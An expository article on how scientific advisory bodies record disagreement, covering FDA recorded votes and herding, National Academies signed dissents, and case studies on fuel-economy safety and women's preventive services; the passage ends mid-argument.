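# Minority Reports and Named Dissent in Scientific Advisory Assessments

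## What is a minority report, and what other ways are there to record disagreement?

A minority report is a statement in which dissenting members of an expert group present their own findings as an alternative to the majority's. They publish it under their names alongside the group's main report. Scientific bodies that advise governments also record disagreement in milder ways. Some publish each member's vote or short signed objections, and others only note that views differ.

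The main reports are assessments, in which appointed experts judge what existing evidence shows, for the use of decision-makers. The experts read published research and hear testimony, but normally run no new experiments. They have to use judgement because the evidence often doesn't fully answer the question. The US National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures*, a set of guides for the volunteer committees that advise the US government, warns that where data are incomplete, the members' "collective experience and reasoned judgment" become crucial. Competent people can then read the same studies and reach different conclusions, and the committee has to decide how much of that disagreement to show.

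### Who asks for an assessment, and what a signature means

The client is usually a government or a group of governments. Federal agencies pay for most of the National Academies' studies. A sponsor helps set the questions but has no control after that. A committee of roughly 10 to 20 unpaid experts gathers evidence mostly in open meetings, deliberates in closed ones, and writes the report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, puts questions to committees it convenes itself, but keeps the final decision under its *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008).

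Two newer bodies assess artificial intelligence. The first writes the International AI Safety Report, which the governments that met at an AI safety summit in Bletchley, England, mandated. Over 100 experts contributed to the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The UN General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must give the Assembly one summary report a year. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel states that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

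The responsibility a member accepts by signing a report varies. At the National Academies, every committee member signs off on the final text, and the whole committee is the "author of record". Whoever drafted a chapter generally gets no individual credit, so a member who signs also answers for chapters that others wrote.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists all 40 members at the front but does not require them to endorse every point. Its disclaimer states that the content represents "a broad consensus" and that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unqualified". The wording comes almost unchanged from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an earlier advisory body, which has "majority consensus" instead of "broad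 consensus".

Contributors to the first International AI Safety Report committed themselves to even less. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the procedures, gave the chair the final say over content and wording, while contributors shared the credit and were listed by name. A name on such a list shows that a person took part, but it is weak evidence that the person agrees with any particular sentence.

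### Consensus, unanimity and majority

Consensus here means a text that no member of the group opposes strongly enough to block, even if it isn't every member's own view. Unanimity requires every member to hold the conclusion. In a majority vote, the group adopts the larger side's answer, and the losing side doesn't have to accept it.

The UN panel's founding shows how much disagreement a consensus can hide. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which the United Nations describes as adoption by consensus. But the negotiators had disagreed sharply, according to *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. That bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel so that they could give it guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The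 governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they settled for a vague text that all of them could accept. Someone who read only the resolution would not know that they had disagreed.

Scientists can weaken a text in the same way. A committee that is split on whether a chemical causes a disease can always agree that it "may play a role". Most National Academies committees end with a unanimous report, but in their guidance the Academies ask members not to reach agreement by substantially weakening their conclusions. They add that an explained disagreement may be more useful in the long run than unanimous findings too limited to help anyone.

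Groups also need a rule for when they can't reach consensus. For the first International AI Safety Report, the chair decided. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the UN panel existed, proposed that an advisory council aim for consensus on the final report and fall back on a two-thirds majority. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments oversee and accept scientists' assessments of climate change, requires disclosure instead. Under the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted and has since amended, a group that can't agree on a report must explain the differing views and, if someone asks, record them.

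### Four things a report can disclose

A report can state that members disagree, how many hold each view, what their reasons are, and what their names are. Suppose, for example, that a government asks a committee of ten whether a cleaning solvent causes kidney disease at workplace concentrations. Seven members think the evidence shows that it does, and three think the evidence falls short.

If the committee doesn't disclose the disagreement, the report reads: *The committee concludes that workplace exposure to the solvent causes kidney disease.* Most readers will assume that all ten experts agree.

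The committee could instead write only that "some members did not share this conclusion." This is unattributed disagreement, which reports that experts differ without identifying them. Readers learn that people who have studied the matter disagree, but they can't tell whether one member objected or nearly half did. A manufacturer and a trade union can each interpret "some" to suit themselves.

Giving numbers removes that latitude, as in *Seven members supported this conclusion and three did not.* But readers can easily read too much into the count, because ten people are not a random sample of the field and whoever chose the committee partly determined the ratio. The count also doesn't show whether the three found a serious flaw or just want more proof before saying that one thing causes another.

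Adding reasons makes the passage longer: *Two of the three held that the main study did not allow for high blood pressure among the workers. The third held that its exposure measurements predate modern ventilation.* A competent reader can now check the objections against the study without knowing who raised them. The reasons also show that the three object on different grounds, so a new study that allowed for blood pressure might persuade two of them but not the third. This is probably the most useful information in the passage for an official deciding whether to wait for more research.

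Finally, the committee can name the dissenters: *Dr Okafor, Dr Lindqvist and Dr Marsh dissented.* Readers can then look up their backgrounds. They have reason to take the dissent more seriously if Okafor has spent twenty years on kidney disease in factory workers, and to look harder at it if Lindqvist has consulted for the solvent's manufacturer. Marsh might have a Nobel Prize for work on cell membranes but no publications on occupational health. The prize would have little bearing on kidneys, but it may be what the newspapers report. Because committees normally publish their membership, readers can also work out which seven members did not dissent.

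A report need not follow these levels in order, and the common ways of recording disagreement combine them differently. A recorded vote is a vote on a set question, published with the tally and usually with each member's name, but it may leave out the reasons. A signed dissent is a statement of disagreement published with the report under its author's name. It gives a reason but shows only the minimum number of members who disagree, because some may decide not to write anything. If Okafor's statement argues that the main study cannot support the majority's conclusion, it is only a signed dissent. If the three go through the evidence themselves and find that the solvent does no harm below a certain concentration, they have written a minority report. Named dissent is the wider term for any published disagreement, by vote or by statement, that tells readers who disagrees.

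Two other methods fall between naming experts and keeping them anonymous. Coded opinions are individual judgements published under numbers or letters, with the experts' names listed separately, so readers can follow what "Expert 4" thinks without knowing which of the ten that is. In a group this small, readers may still be able to identify an expert, since an objection about blood pressure could point to the committee's only specialist in it. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities or estimates. If the ten had gone through one, it might have shown that the seven-to-three split on a yes-or-no question hid a gradual spread of views, with the most doubtful of the seven at 60 per cent and the least doubtful of the three at 50.

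### What the rules of five bodies provide

The table compares five bodies on the four points, based on their written rules. The FDA guidance dates from 2008 and is still listed as final, the National Academies' guides are from the 2000s, and the IPCC's principles include amendments up to October 2013. The rules of the International AI Safety Report date from February 2024 and covered the two editions of the first report. The only source for the UN panel is its founding resolution, which contains nothing on voting, consensus or dissent. As Oweke points out, the panel has to write its own procedures.

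| Body | That members disagree | How many hold each view | Their reasons | Their names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committees | Yes, when a vote is split | Yes | Optional: members may explain their votes | Yes, with every member's vote |
| US National Academies | Yes, the report should address it | No rule | Yes, including dissents of up to 5,000 words | Dissents have individual authors; no rule on naming anyone else |
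| IPCC | Yes, if consensus fails | No rule | Yes, the differing views must be explained | No rule |
| International AI Safety Report, under the UK government's procedures | Yes, for the wider field; for the advisory panel, if its members wish | No rule | Yes, for the wider field | No rule; advisory panel members may have their views noted |
| UN scientific panel on AI, under the UN General Assembly's resolution | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

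"No rule" means that the body may choose. For example, a footnote in the International AI Safety Report could include a name, because the procedures neither require nor forbid it. The rules also differ in whom they protect. The report's procedures give the right to that footnote to advisory panel members nominated by governments and the UN, but not to the scientists who write the text.

The UN panel's blank row has already drawn criticism. The panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that its first report smooths over the disagreements. They want the panel to explain how it handles minority positions and what threshold counts as consensus, and to present competing views with the basis for each. A report could do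 all of this without naming dissenters, but it would need to give reasons, and perhaps numbers.

So names are worth recording only if they add something to the reasons and numbers. The FDA thinks they do. It rejects secret ballots for its committees because each member's opinion should be "clearly understood and identified with that expert". The National Academies, by contrast, remove the names of outside reviewers from their comments on a draft report before the authors see them, so that reviewers will speak freely, though the published report lists who the reviewers were. Both institutions want honest expert opinion, but they disagree, at least for these two groups, about whether attaching names to opinions helps or hinders it.

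Naming dissenters might reduce candour. It might also affect a report's perceived authority, meaning how far readers believe the report, trust its authors and accept decisions based on it. A list of dissenters might damage that authority, or strengthen it by showing that the committee has nothing to hide. Both effects could be larger when a dissenter is an eminent expert, a researcher whose reputation, from a major prize for example, leads the public to give their view extra weight. Marsh's Nobel Prize could matter more to the public than Okafor's twenty years. If a report already tells readers how many experts disagree and why, what are the benefits and drawbacks of adding the names?

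## How do recorded votes work at the US Food and Drug Administration?

The FDA publishes each member's vote and transcripts of its committee meetings. The transcripts go back to 1996, so researchers have been able to check whether members vote independently and how often the agency takes their advice.

### From the question to the decision

The FDA doesn't have to consult a committee about a new drug, and usually doesn't. It convenes one when its staff find the decision hard, for instance because the trial results conflict or patients have no other treatment. Most members are doctors and scientists. Some serve for several years, and others join for a single meeting because they know the disease. Patient and consumer representatives can also vote.

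Before the meeting, the agency and the manufacturer send the members briefing material, and the agency drafts the questions. Under its 2008 guidance, the questions should be worded neutrally, with few qualifiers and no double negatives. Members can ask what a question means before the vote but not during it. The wording matters because members vote only on what the agency asked. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that some committees had voted on whether the evidence supported approval and others on whether approval should "be delayed". A member who likes a drug but wants one more trial could vote yes on both questions.

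The meeting usually lasts a day, and the public can attend. The manufacturer and the FDA's staff present their analyses, and the members question them. Many meetings also leave time for comments from patients, doctors and others in the audience. The members then discuss the question among themselves. The FDA wants the chair to draw out everyone's views before the vote, including those of nonvoting members, so that nothing important comes up for the first time afterward.

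All the members then vote at once, normally by pressing a button. After the count, each member states their vote for the record, in seating order, and usually gives their reasons. If members understood the question differently, the chair can reword it and call another vote. The agency then makes its own decision.

Publishing the names lets researchers study who votes for what. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021), an economic study of these committees, found that patient representatives were more likely than other members to vote yes and consumer representatives were more likely to vote no. An official who knows this can interpret a narrow result more carefully. A record of each voter's role without the name would serve this purpose almost as well.

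### Why members no longer vote in turn

Members used to vote one after another. The chair picked someone to start, and that person announced and explained their vote before the next person spoke. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), the member called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, uses transcripts to date the change to simultaneous voting to 1 August 2007. The FDA published its draft guidance that November and the final version in August 2008. The switch may not have been complete by 1 August 2007, since Wood, commenting on the draft a couple of weeks after it appeared, still described voting in turn as the current practice.

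The FDA worried that members who vote late might copy those who vote early. This can happen even when every member honestly tries to get the answer right. Suppose a committee of ten must decide whether a drug works. At the outset, yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and each member's private judgement is right 70 per cent of the time. The first member votes as she judges. The second also follows his own judgement, because if he disagrees with her, the two opinions cancel out and he has no reason to prefer hers. The third member has heard two yes votes, but his own judgement is no.

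If the drug works, the chance that the first two judge yes and the third judges no is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. If it doesn't work, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The probability that the drug works, given all three judgements, is therefore

0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063) = 0.70.

So the third member should vote yes, against his own judgement. The fourth member knows that he would have voted yes whatever he thought, so she learns nothing from his vote and is in the same position he was. Everyone after her votes yes for the same reason. The ten yes votes therefore reflect only two people's judgements.

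A reader who treats those ten votes as independent judgements will be far too confident. Ten independent yes votes would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of being right, but this tally reflects only two judgements, so the chance is about 84 per cent. Voting in turn also makes unanimity more likely. Under these assumptions, ten people voting in turn are unanimous whenever the first two agree, which happens 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent if they voted simultaneously.

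Economists call this herding, and the FDA's guidance cites a 1992 model of it by the economist Abhijit Banerjee. Herding differs from going along with the group to protect one's reputation. The example leaves out that real members talk for hours before they vote, and that in the old system they heard each other's reasons as well as votes. It also treats members as equally reliable, which they aren't. A specialist whose judgement was right 90 per cent of the time should stick to a no after hearing the same two yes votes, because the probability that the drug works would then be only 38 per cent.

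### How much herding was there?

Newham and Midjord compared voting in turn with simultaneous voting, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions from FDA advisory committee meetings between 1996 and August 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48 per cent of the 375 questions where members voted in turn, and on 29 per cent of the 438 where they voted simultaneously.

That drop fits herding, but it could have other causes, such as harder cases in the later years. So Newham and Midjord built a statistical model with two types of member. One type votes only on private judgement, and the other also considers the votes so far. Members who vote simultaneously can't see each other's choices, so how often they agree helps to establish how reliable their private judgements are. The order of yes and no votes in the older meetings then shows how much the early votes swayed the later ones.

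They estimated that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, in which the member would have voted differently without hearing the others. The second number is much smaller because a willing follower usually agrees with the earlier voters anyway. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones (55 against 38 per cent), and patient representatives were the least prone. They also estimated the reliability of a member's private judgement at about 80 per cent, somewhat better than in the example above.

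Nine per cent is roughly one vote in a committee of eleven, and one vote can turn a ten-to-one result into a unanimous one. When Newham and Midjord simulated committees that began with no leaning either way, 25 per cent of the results were unanimous if members voted in turn and 9 per cent if they voted simultaneously.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for most of the drop in unanimity. It covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and finds a similar fall, from about 45 per cent of questions to 26 per cent. It argues that the voting rule changed the discussion before the vote. Members who have to vote at the same time need to get information from their colleagues during that discussion, whereas members who expect to hear the others' votes and reasons before voting can take a less active part.

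The transcripts partly support this. After the switch, members put more of their questions to each other by name and shared the speaking time more equally. The discussions were also broader, judging by how widely the words used in a meeting differed in meaning. This broader discussion accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. The rest of the fall, which would include any effect of herding, was too small to distinguish from chance.

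The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Newham and Midjord's model leaves out discussion, so some of the agreement it classifies as herding may have come from a narrow conversation. The rival study compares the years before and after the switch with no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules over the same period. Herding and narrow conversation plausibly both occurred. Either way, unanimous votes from before 2007 deserve less weight than they appear to carry.

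One finding points away from herding. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined a panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority. This held both when members voted in turn and when they voted simultaneously, as they evidently did at some meetings well before 2007. If late voters mostly copied early ones, they should have been in the minority less often. But the analysis excluded unanimous votes, where herding would have most of its effect.

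Simultaneous voting also seems to have improved the advice. Of the drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 from the earlier period later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 from the later period. This difference is based on 11 withdrawals and is not statistically significant. The evidence from boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious label warnings, is stronger. Among drugs that started without one, 33 per cent from the earlier period later received one, compared with 9 per cent from the later period, and the difference remained after the analysis adjusted for the shorter time that newer drugs had been on sale.

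After this change, the FDA still makes each member's vote public by name, but members can't see anyone else's vote until they have cast their own.

### How often the agency follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against the committee in 22 per cent of them. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported at the time that the agency was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases, for example by refusing a drug that the committee had supported.

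Daval and colleagues covered 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021, of which 298 produced a recommendation that they could compare with what the FDA did. The agency's action matched the vote in 88 per cent of these. For new drugs, the rate depends heavily on how long one waits before checking:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA's decision matched after one year | FDA's decision matched by November 2022 |
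|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The right-hand column leaves out eight votes that a later committee vote replaced.)

By the end of the period, the FDA had approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against. At one year's follow-up, however, the results were mostly consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found. The FDA had by then held back 22 drugs with a favourable vote and approved 8 with an unfavourable one, so it was stricter than its committees in 73 per cent of the disagreements. Later approvals reversed this pattern. Among the drugs that the FDA approved, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. A company can run another trial in those two years, so approval after an unfavourable vote does not necessarily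 mean that the FDA ignored its advisers. However, it rarely consulted them again about the new data.

High agreement doesn't prove that the votes influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may be predicting what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA may assemble committees that favour the decision it wants.

The size of the majority seems to matter. The FDA was less likely to overrule a united panel in Zhang and colleagues' data, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. In the *Management Science* study, the agency agreed with 97 per cent of unanimous recommendations and 82 per cent of majority ones. Unanimous cases are probably easier, which would explain part of the gap. But if officials do treat unanimity as extra evidence, it was a problem that the old procedure produced so many unanimous votes.

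### Aducanumab

The best-known clash between a committee and the agency concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. The FDA took it to its committee on nervous-system drugs in November 2020. Patients had no good alternative, but the evidence that the drug slowed mental decline was weak. One of Biogen's two large trials had suggested a benefit and the other had not. The FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. No member voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

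The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market because of its effect on a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The marker here was the amount of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on approval by that route. Three members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-authored Daval and colleagues' study, which cites the case as an example of how overruling advisers without adequate justification can damage the agency's reputation.

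The recorded vote worked as hoped here. The tally alone would have been enough to stop anyone from claiming that the experts had been evenly divided, but journalists needed the names to go straight to the people who had voted no and ask them why. The vote showed only what the committee thought of one trial, however, and the FDA then approved the drug on a ground that the question did not cover.

### Should the committees vote at all?

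Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, wanted fewer votes. He once suggested that committees might do better to discuss products without voting on them, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. There is a reasonable case for this, since a yes-or-no question groups together people with quite different views, and the result can depend on the wording. News coverage also tends to focus on the tally rather than the day's discussion. The FDA's guidance treats the discussion as an important part of the advice, and some meetings, such as those on how to design a trial, have always ended without a vote.

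The agency held a public listening session on reforming its committees in June 2024. In August, the consumer group Public Citizen's newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, ran an article by Robert Steinbrook defending voting. The newsletter has since called the move away from votes a bad idea because the committees' advice supports the agency's credibility.

The defenders of voting seem to have the stronger argument. Members already explain their votes, so abolishing the vote would add no nuance to the transcript, and it would remove the one part of the record that an official can't summarise selectively. If the aducanumab committee had only held a discussion, the FDA could have said that its advisers "raised questions", and the public would have had to read the whole transcript to learn that none of them had accepted the central claim. The complaint about the wording of the questions is fair,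 but it is a reason to write better ones.

By 2025 the dispute had shifted to whether the committees should meet at all. That September, George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, said the agency wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. He thought they created a lot of work and had become redundant because the FDA had started publishing the letters explaining its rejections. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied in the same KFF Health News report that the agency informs the public through these letters after it has made a decision, whereas it gets outside advice from a meeting beforehand.

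An FDA official was harsher in March 2026, telling reporters that committees were costly and slow and that their members "do not do their homework". He spoke on condition of anonymity, at a briefing where he also criticised an experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch as saying that officials should either give their reasons under their own names or keep quiet.

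### Votes in 2026

The FDA still has more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress. But they meet much less often than they used to. Meetings on prescription drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Across all committees, the agency held 38 meetings in 2024 and 14 in 2025, by Lawrence's count.

The investment bank Jefferies counted only seven meetings in 2025, apparently because it left out those that weren't about particular products. The FDA went against the committee after three of the seven, compared with 16 per cent of the time from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* ("adcomm" is industry shorthand for an advisory committee). Seven meetings are too few to show a trend, and the disagreements went in both directions, with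 two approvals after a no vote and one rejection after a yes.

After July 2025 the FDA convened no panel on a drug application for nine months. It then scheduled two for 30 April 2026, both on AstraZeneca cancer drugs. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* quotes a consultant who thought it premature to call this a return to normal. In June a panel unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July another panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, which, according to Fidler (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, lack substantive evidence of safety and benefit.

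In September the FDA began a national search for new committee members and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its work (FDA, 2026). This differs sharply from Tidmarsh's position a year earlier, but the agency's leadership keeps changing. Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that the agency had another acting commissioner by December.

Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new committee members, a decision career staff used to make. If politicians pick experts who already agree with them, simultaneous voting offers no protection, because members can vote independently and still produce the result the politicians wanted.

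## How do academies and regulators' panels publish signed dissents?

Committees at the US National Academies deliberate in private and release one report in the name of the whole group, so outsiders learn of a disagreement only if the report mentions it. A member who can't accept the result may publish a signed dissent in the same volume. European regulators give their experts a similar right.

### How the National Academies approve a report

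Each National Academies study starts from a statement of task, which lists the questions the committee has to answer. Within ten days of a closed meeting, the Academies post a summary that lists who attended and what topics came up, but not what anyone concluded. Until publication, members may tell journalists what the study is about and who is on the committee, but nothing about its findings. Drafts stay confidential even after publication, according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a cautious sentence in the final report was more strongly worded in an earlier draft.

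Once all members are satisfied with a draft, it goes to outside reviewers, who judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions rather than whether they personally agree. The committee must answer their comments in writing but may reject them, and one or two independent monitors decide whether the answers are good enough. All members must approve the revised text before the Academies release it.

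Taken literally, the last approval gives every member a veto. The right to dissent presumably makes members less likely to use it, because they can approve a report containing a conclusion they reject as long as their objection is published with it.

### What a member who disagrees may do

The Academies' review guidelines describe a dissent as a "final recourse". The report should first deal openly with the disagreement. A member who is still dissatisfied can write a statement of up to 5,000 words that sets out the points in dispute and the arguments for the minority view. The statement becomes an appendix to the report, and both the introduction and the table of contents must mention it.

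A dissent may not go beyond the statement of task, misrepresent the majority or contain other inaccuracies. If anyone questions whether material belongs in a dissent, the chair of the committee that oversees all the Academies' reviews decides. The outside reviewers read the dissent as part of the draft. Their comments go to its author, who should consider them but doesn't have to reply in writing. A dissent therefore gets a lighter review than the main report, for which the committee has to answer every reviewer and satisfy a monitor.

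The guidelines don't mention a reply by the majority. In practice a committee can print one, as the 2011 committee on women's health did, or rely on the main text alone, as the 2002 committee on fuel economy did.

The National Academies' older review guidelines say that dissents occur "on rare occasion". They give no count, but the institution was then producing 200 to 300 reports a year. Some of the fiercest dissents were about radiation. The current guidelines still require all authors to approve the revised draft, but they are shorter and don't mention dissent. This omission is weak evidence that the right to dissent no longer exists, because the older documents also described that right in a separate leaflet on how studies work.

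The right to dissent matters little on a committee whose members already agree, so its value depends on who is appointed. In September 2025 the Academies published a report reaffirming that greenhouse gases endanger human health, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was trying to repeal its own finding that they do. The 16 authors included a former consultant to oil and gas companies and a former Chevron fellow, according to Harvey and Waldman (2025), in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. The Department of Energy had recently issued a rival report by five authors, all known opponents of mainstream climate science. Agreement among the 16 is better evidence than agreement among the five, which means little because they were chosen for views they already held.

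### Fuel economy and road deaths, 2002

In 2000 Congress asked the Academies to evaluate the fuel-economy standards that carmakers had faced since the 1970s. A manufacturer had to reach a set average mileage across all the cars it sold, and one way to do that was to make them smaller and lighter. Critics said this killed people. The Academies' committee had 13 members and less than five months to write a draft.

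In 2002 the National Research Council, then the Academies' operating arm, published *Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards*. The report found that cars had become lighter and smaller in the late 1970s and early 1980s, partly because of the standards, and that this had probably caused an extra 1,300 to 2,600 deaths in 1993. It gives this as the conclusion of "all but two members of the committee". A footnote names the two as David Greene, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Maryann Keller. It says they disagreed only about safety, where they thought the uncertainty was much greater and the effect might have been zero. All of this is in the summary, so readers can learn who dissented and broadly why without turning to the dissent in the appendix.

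In a statement that the National Academies printed as Appendix A, Greene and Keller called the effect of fuel economy on safety "not measurable by any known means at the present time". They thought two mistakes had made the effect look measurable.

The first mistake is to reason from one car to all cars. In a crash between two vehicles, the people in the lighter one are more likely to die. Nobody on the committee disputed that. But the danger comes from the difference in weight. When two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ meet head-on at speeds v₁ and v₂, the first one's speed changes by

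Δv₁ = (v₁ + v₂) × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂).

If a 1,000 kg car hits a 2,000 kg car and their speeds add up to 90 km/h, the lighter car's speed changes by 60 km/h and the heavier one's by 30 km/h. The risk of death rises with roughly the fourth power of that change, so people in the lighter car face about 2⁴ = 16 times the risk. If both cars were 10 per cent lighter, at 900 and 1,800 kg, their speeds would still change by 60 and 30 km/h, so the risk would not rise for people in either car.

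The second mistake is to attribute the effects of the driver or the road to the vehicle. Younger drivers tend to have smaller cars. Small cars are also more common in cities, where pedestrians make up a larger share of road deaths (42 per cent in Washington, D.C., against 3 per cent in Wyoming). Studies found that the road user was a major factor in about 95 per cent of crashes and the vehicle in only about 10 per cent. A small error in adjusting for drivers could therefore be larger than any effect of vehicle weight.

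Greene and Keller then used a 1997 study by Charles Kahane, of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to predict what would happen if every car and light truck lost 10 per cent of its weight. They considered Kahane's study by far the best on the subject.

| Type of crash | Predicted change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Between cars and light trucks | +26 |
| With pedestrians and cyclists | −265 |
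| With heavy trucks | +255 |
| Rollovers | +339 |
| With fixed objects | +491 |
| Total | +846 (± 147) |

The first three rows almost cancel out, as the argument about relative weight predicts. The other two, which cover single-vehicle crashes, show more than 800 extra deaths and are a problem for the dissenters. They doubted those rows because lighter cars did as well as heavy ones in the government's frontal crash tests, and because a standard measure of how easily a vehicle tips over showed no relation to weight among cars or among trucks. If heavier vehicles do better in real crashes but not in tests, the cause might be some difference between drivers. The dissenters conceded that weight has one real advantage, since a heavy vehicle is more likely to knock down the tree or pole it hits. By their own generous estimate, that could account for about 100 of the deaths.

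The dissenters also compared national road deaths with average fuel economy from 1966 to 1999 and found no significant relationship. The test was very unlikely to detect one, because the effect the majority estimated was a few per cent of all road deaths, built up over more than a decade, and year-to-year economic changes would easily hide it.

The dissenters make a good case that the majority's range was too narrow. An eight-member Academies panel had reviewed Kahane's work in 1996 and declined to endorse its numbers for much the same reasons. Their case that the effect might be zero is weaker, because it requires setting aside the half of the best available study that went against them. Since the dissenters supplied their own calculations and an alternative conclusion, their dissent was a minority report on one issue.

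The two sides disagreed about deaths but were closer on policy. Both thought that the mix of vehicle weights on the road mattered and that making the heaviest vehicles lighter could save lives. The full committee recommended that the government consider fuel-economy targets that vary with a vehicle's attributes, such as weight, so that carmakers would gain less from shrinking their vehicles.

Regulators took up that idea. NHTSA's *Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks Model Years 2008–2011* (2006) gave each truck a target based on its "footprint", the wheelbase multiplied by the track width. Smaller trucks had to meet higher targets, which removed the reward for downsizing. Using size rather than weight also suited the dissenters' argument that aluminium and better steel can make a vehicle lighter without making it smaller, since carmakers still benefit from doing so under a footprint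 rule. That doesn't mean NHTSA got the idea from the dissenters.

Later summaries left out the disagreement. According to a heading in the next fuel-economy rule (NHTSA, 2009), the 2002 report found that large increases "would adversely affect safety" unless the standards depended on vehicle attributes. The report had predicted only that some additional deaths would occur if carmakers responded by making vehicles lighter or smaller, and had called the size of the effect uncertain.

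Naming the dissenters also let critics attack them personally. Leonard Evans, a leading traffic safety researcher whose book the dissent cites several times, did so in *Does CAFE Kill?*, remarks published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group opposed to much government regulation. Before addressing the dissenters' argument, he called Greene "an environmental zealot" and described Keller as an automotive journalist. He granted that they had correctly stated a basic truth about crashes but thought they had drawn indefensible conclusions from it. He also turned the majority's estimate for 1993 into a toll of 1,300 to 2,600 deaths "a year" and blamed all of it on the standards.

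### Preventive services for women, 2011

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required new private insurance plans to cover certain preventive services without charging patients. The health department had to decide which services for women to add to those already listed in the law, and it asked the Institute of Medicine, the Academies' health branch, for advice. A committee of 16, including specialists in disease prevention and women's health, wrote *Clinical Preventive Services for Women* (2011). The committee first met in November 2010 and published its report the following July, according to *Women's Preventive Health Service Coverage Guidelines* (2020), a timeline by the Center for Reproductive Rights, which had urged the committee to include contraception. The report recommended eight services, including all approved forms of contraception, support for breastfeeding and screening for domestic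 violence.

The only dissenter, the economist Lo Sasso (2011), urged the department to add nothing until someone had reviewed the evidence systematically. In *Dissent and Response*, he criticized the committee for going ahead despite the deadline, with what he called a "zeal to recommend something", but he didn't blame it for the deadline itself, which the law had set.

Lo Sasso's most specific criticism was that the committee had not said how much weight it gave each of its four categories of evidence, which ranged from high-quality systematic reviews down to guidelines by professional organisations, which may have an interest in promoting their own services. Readers therefore couldn't tell why one service had made the list and another hadn't. He thought the result depended largely on who was on the committee, and wrote that its judgements had been "filtered through a lens of advocacy".

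He also wanted a proper way of deciding what insurance should cover for free, and borrowed one from two health economists. Suppose that a service costs P, that it lowers the chance of a hospital stay from pₙ to p_y, and that the stay costs E. The service works if pₙ is greater than p_y. It pays for itself if

(pₙ − p_y) × E > P.

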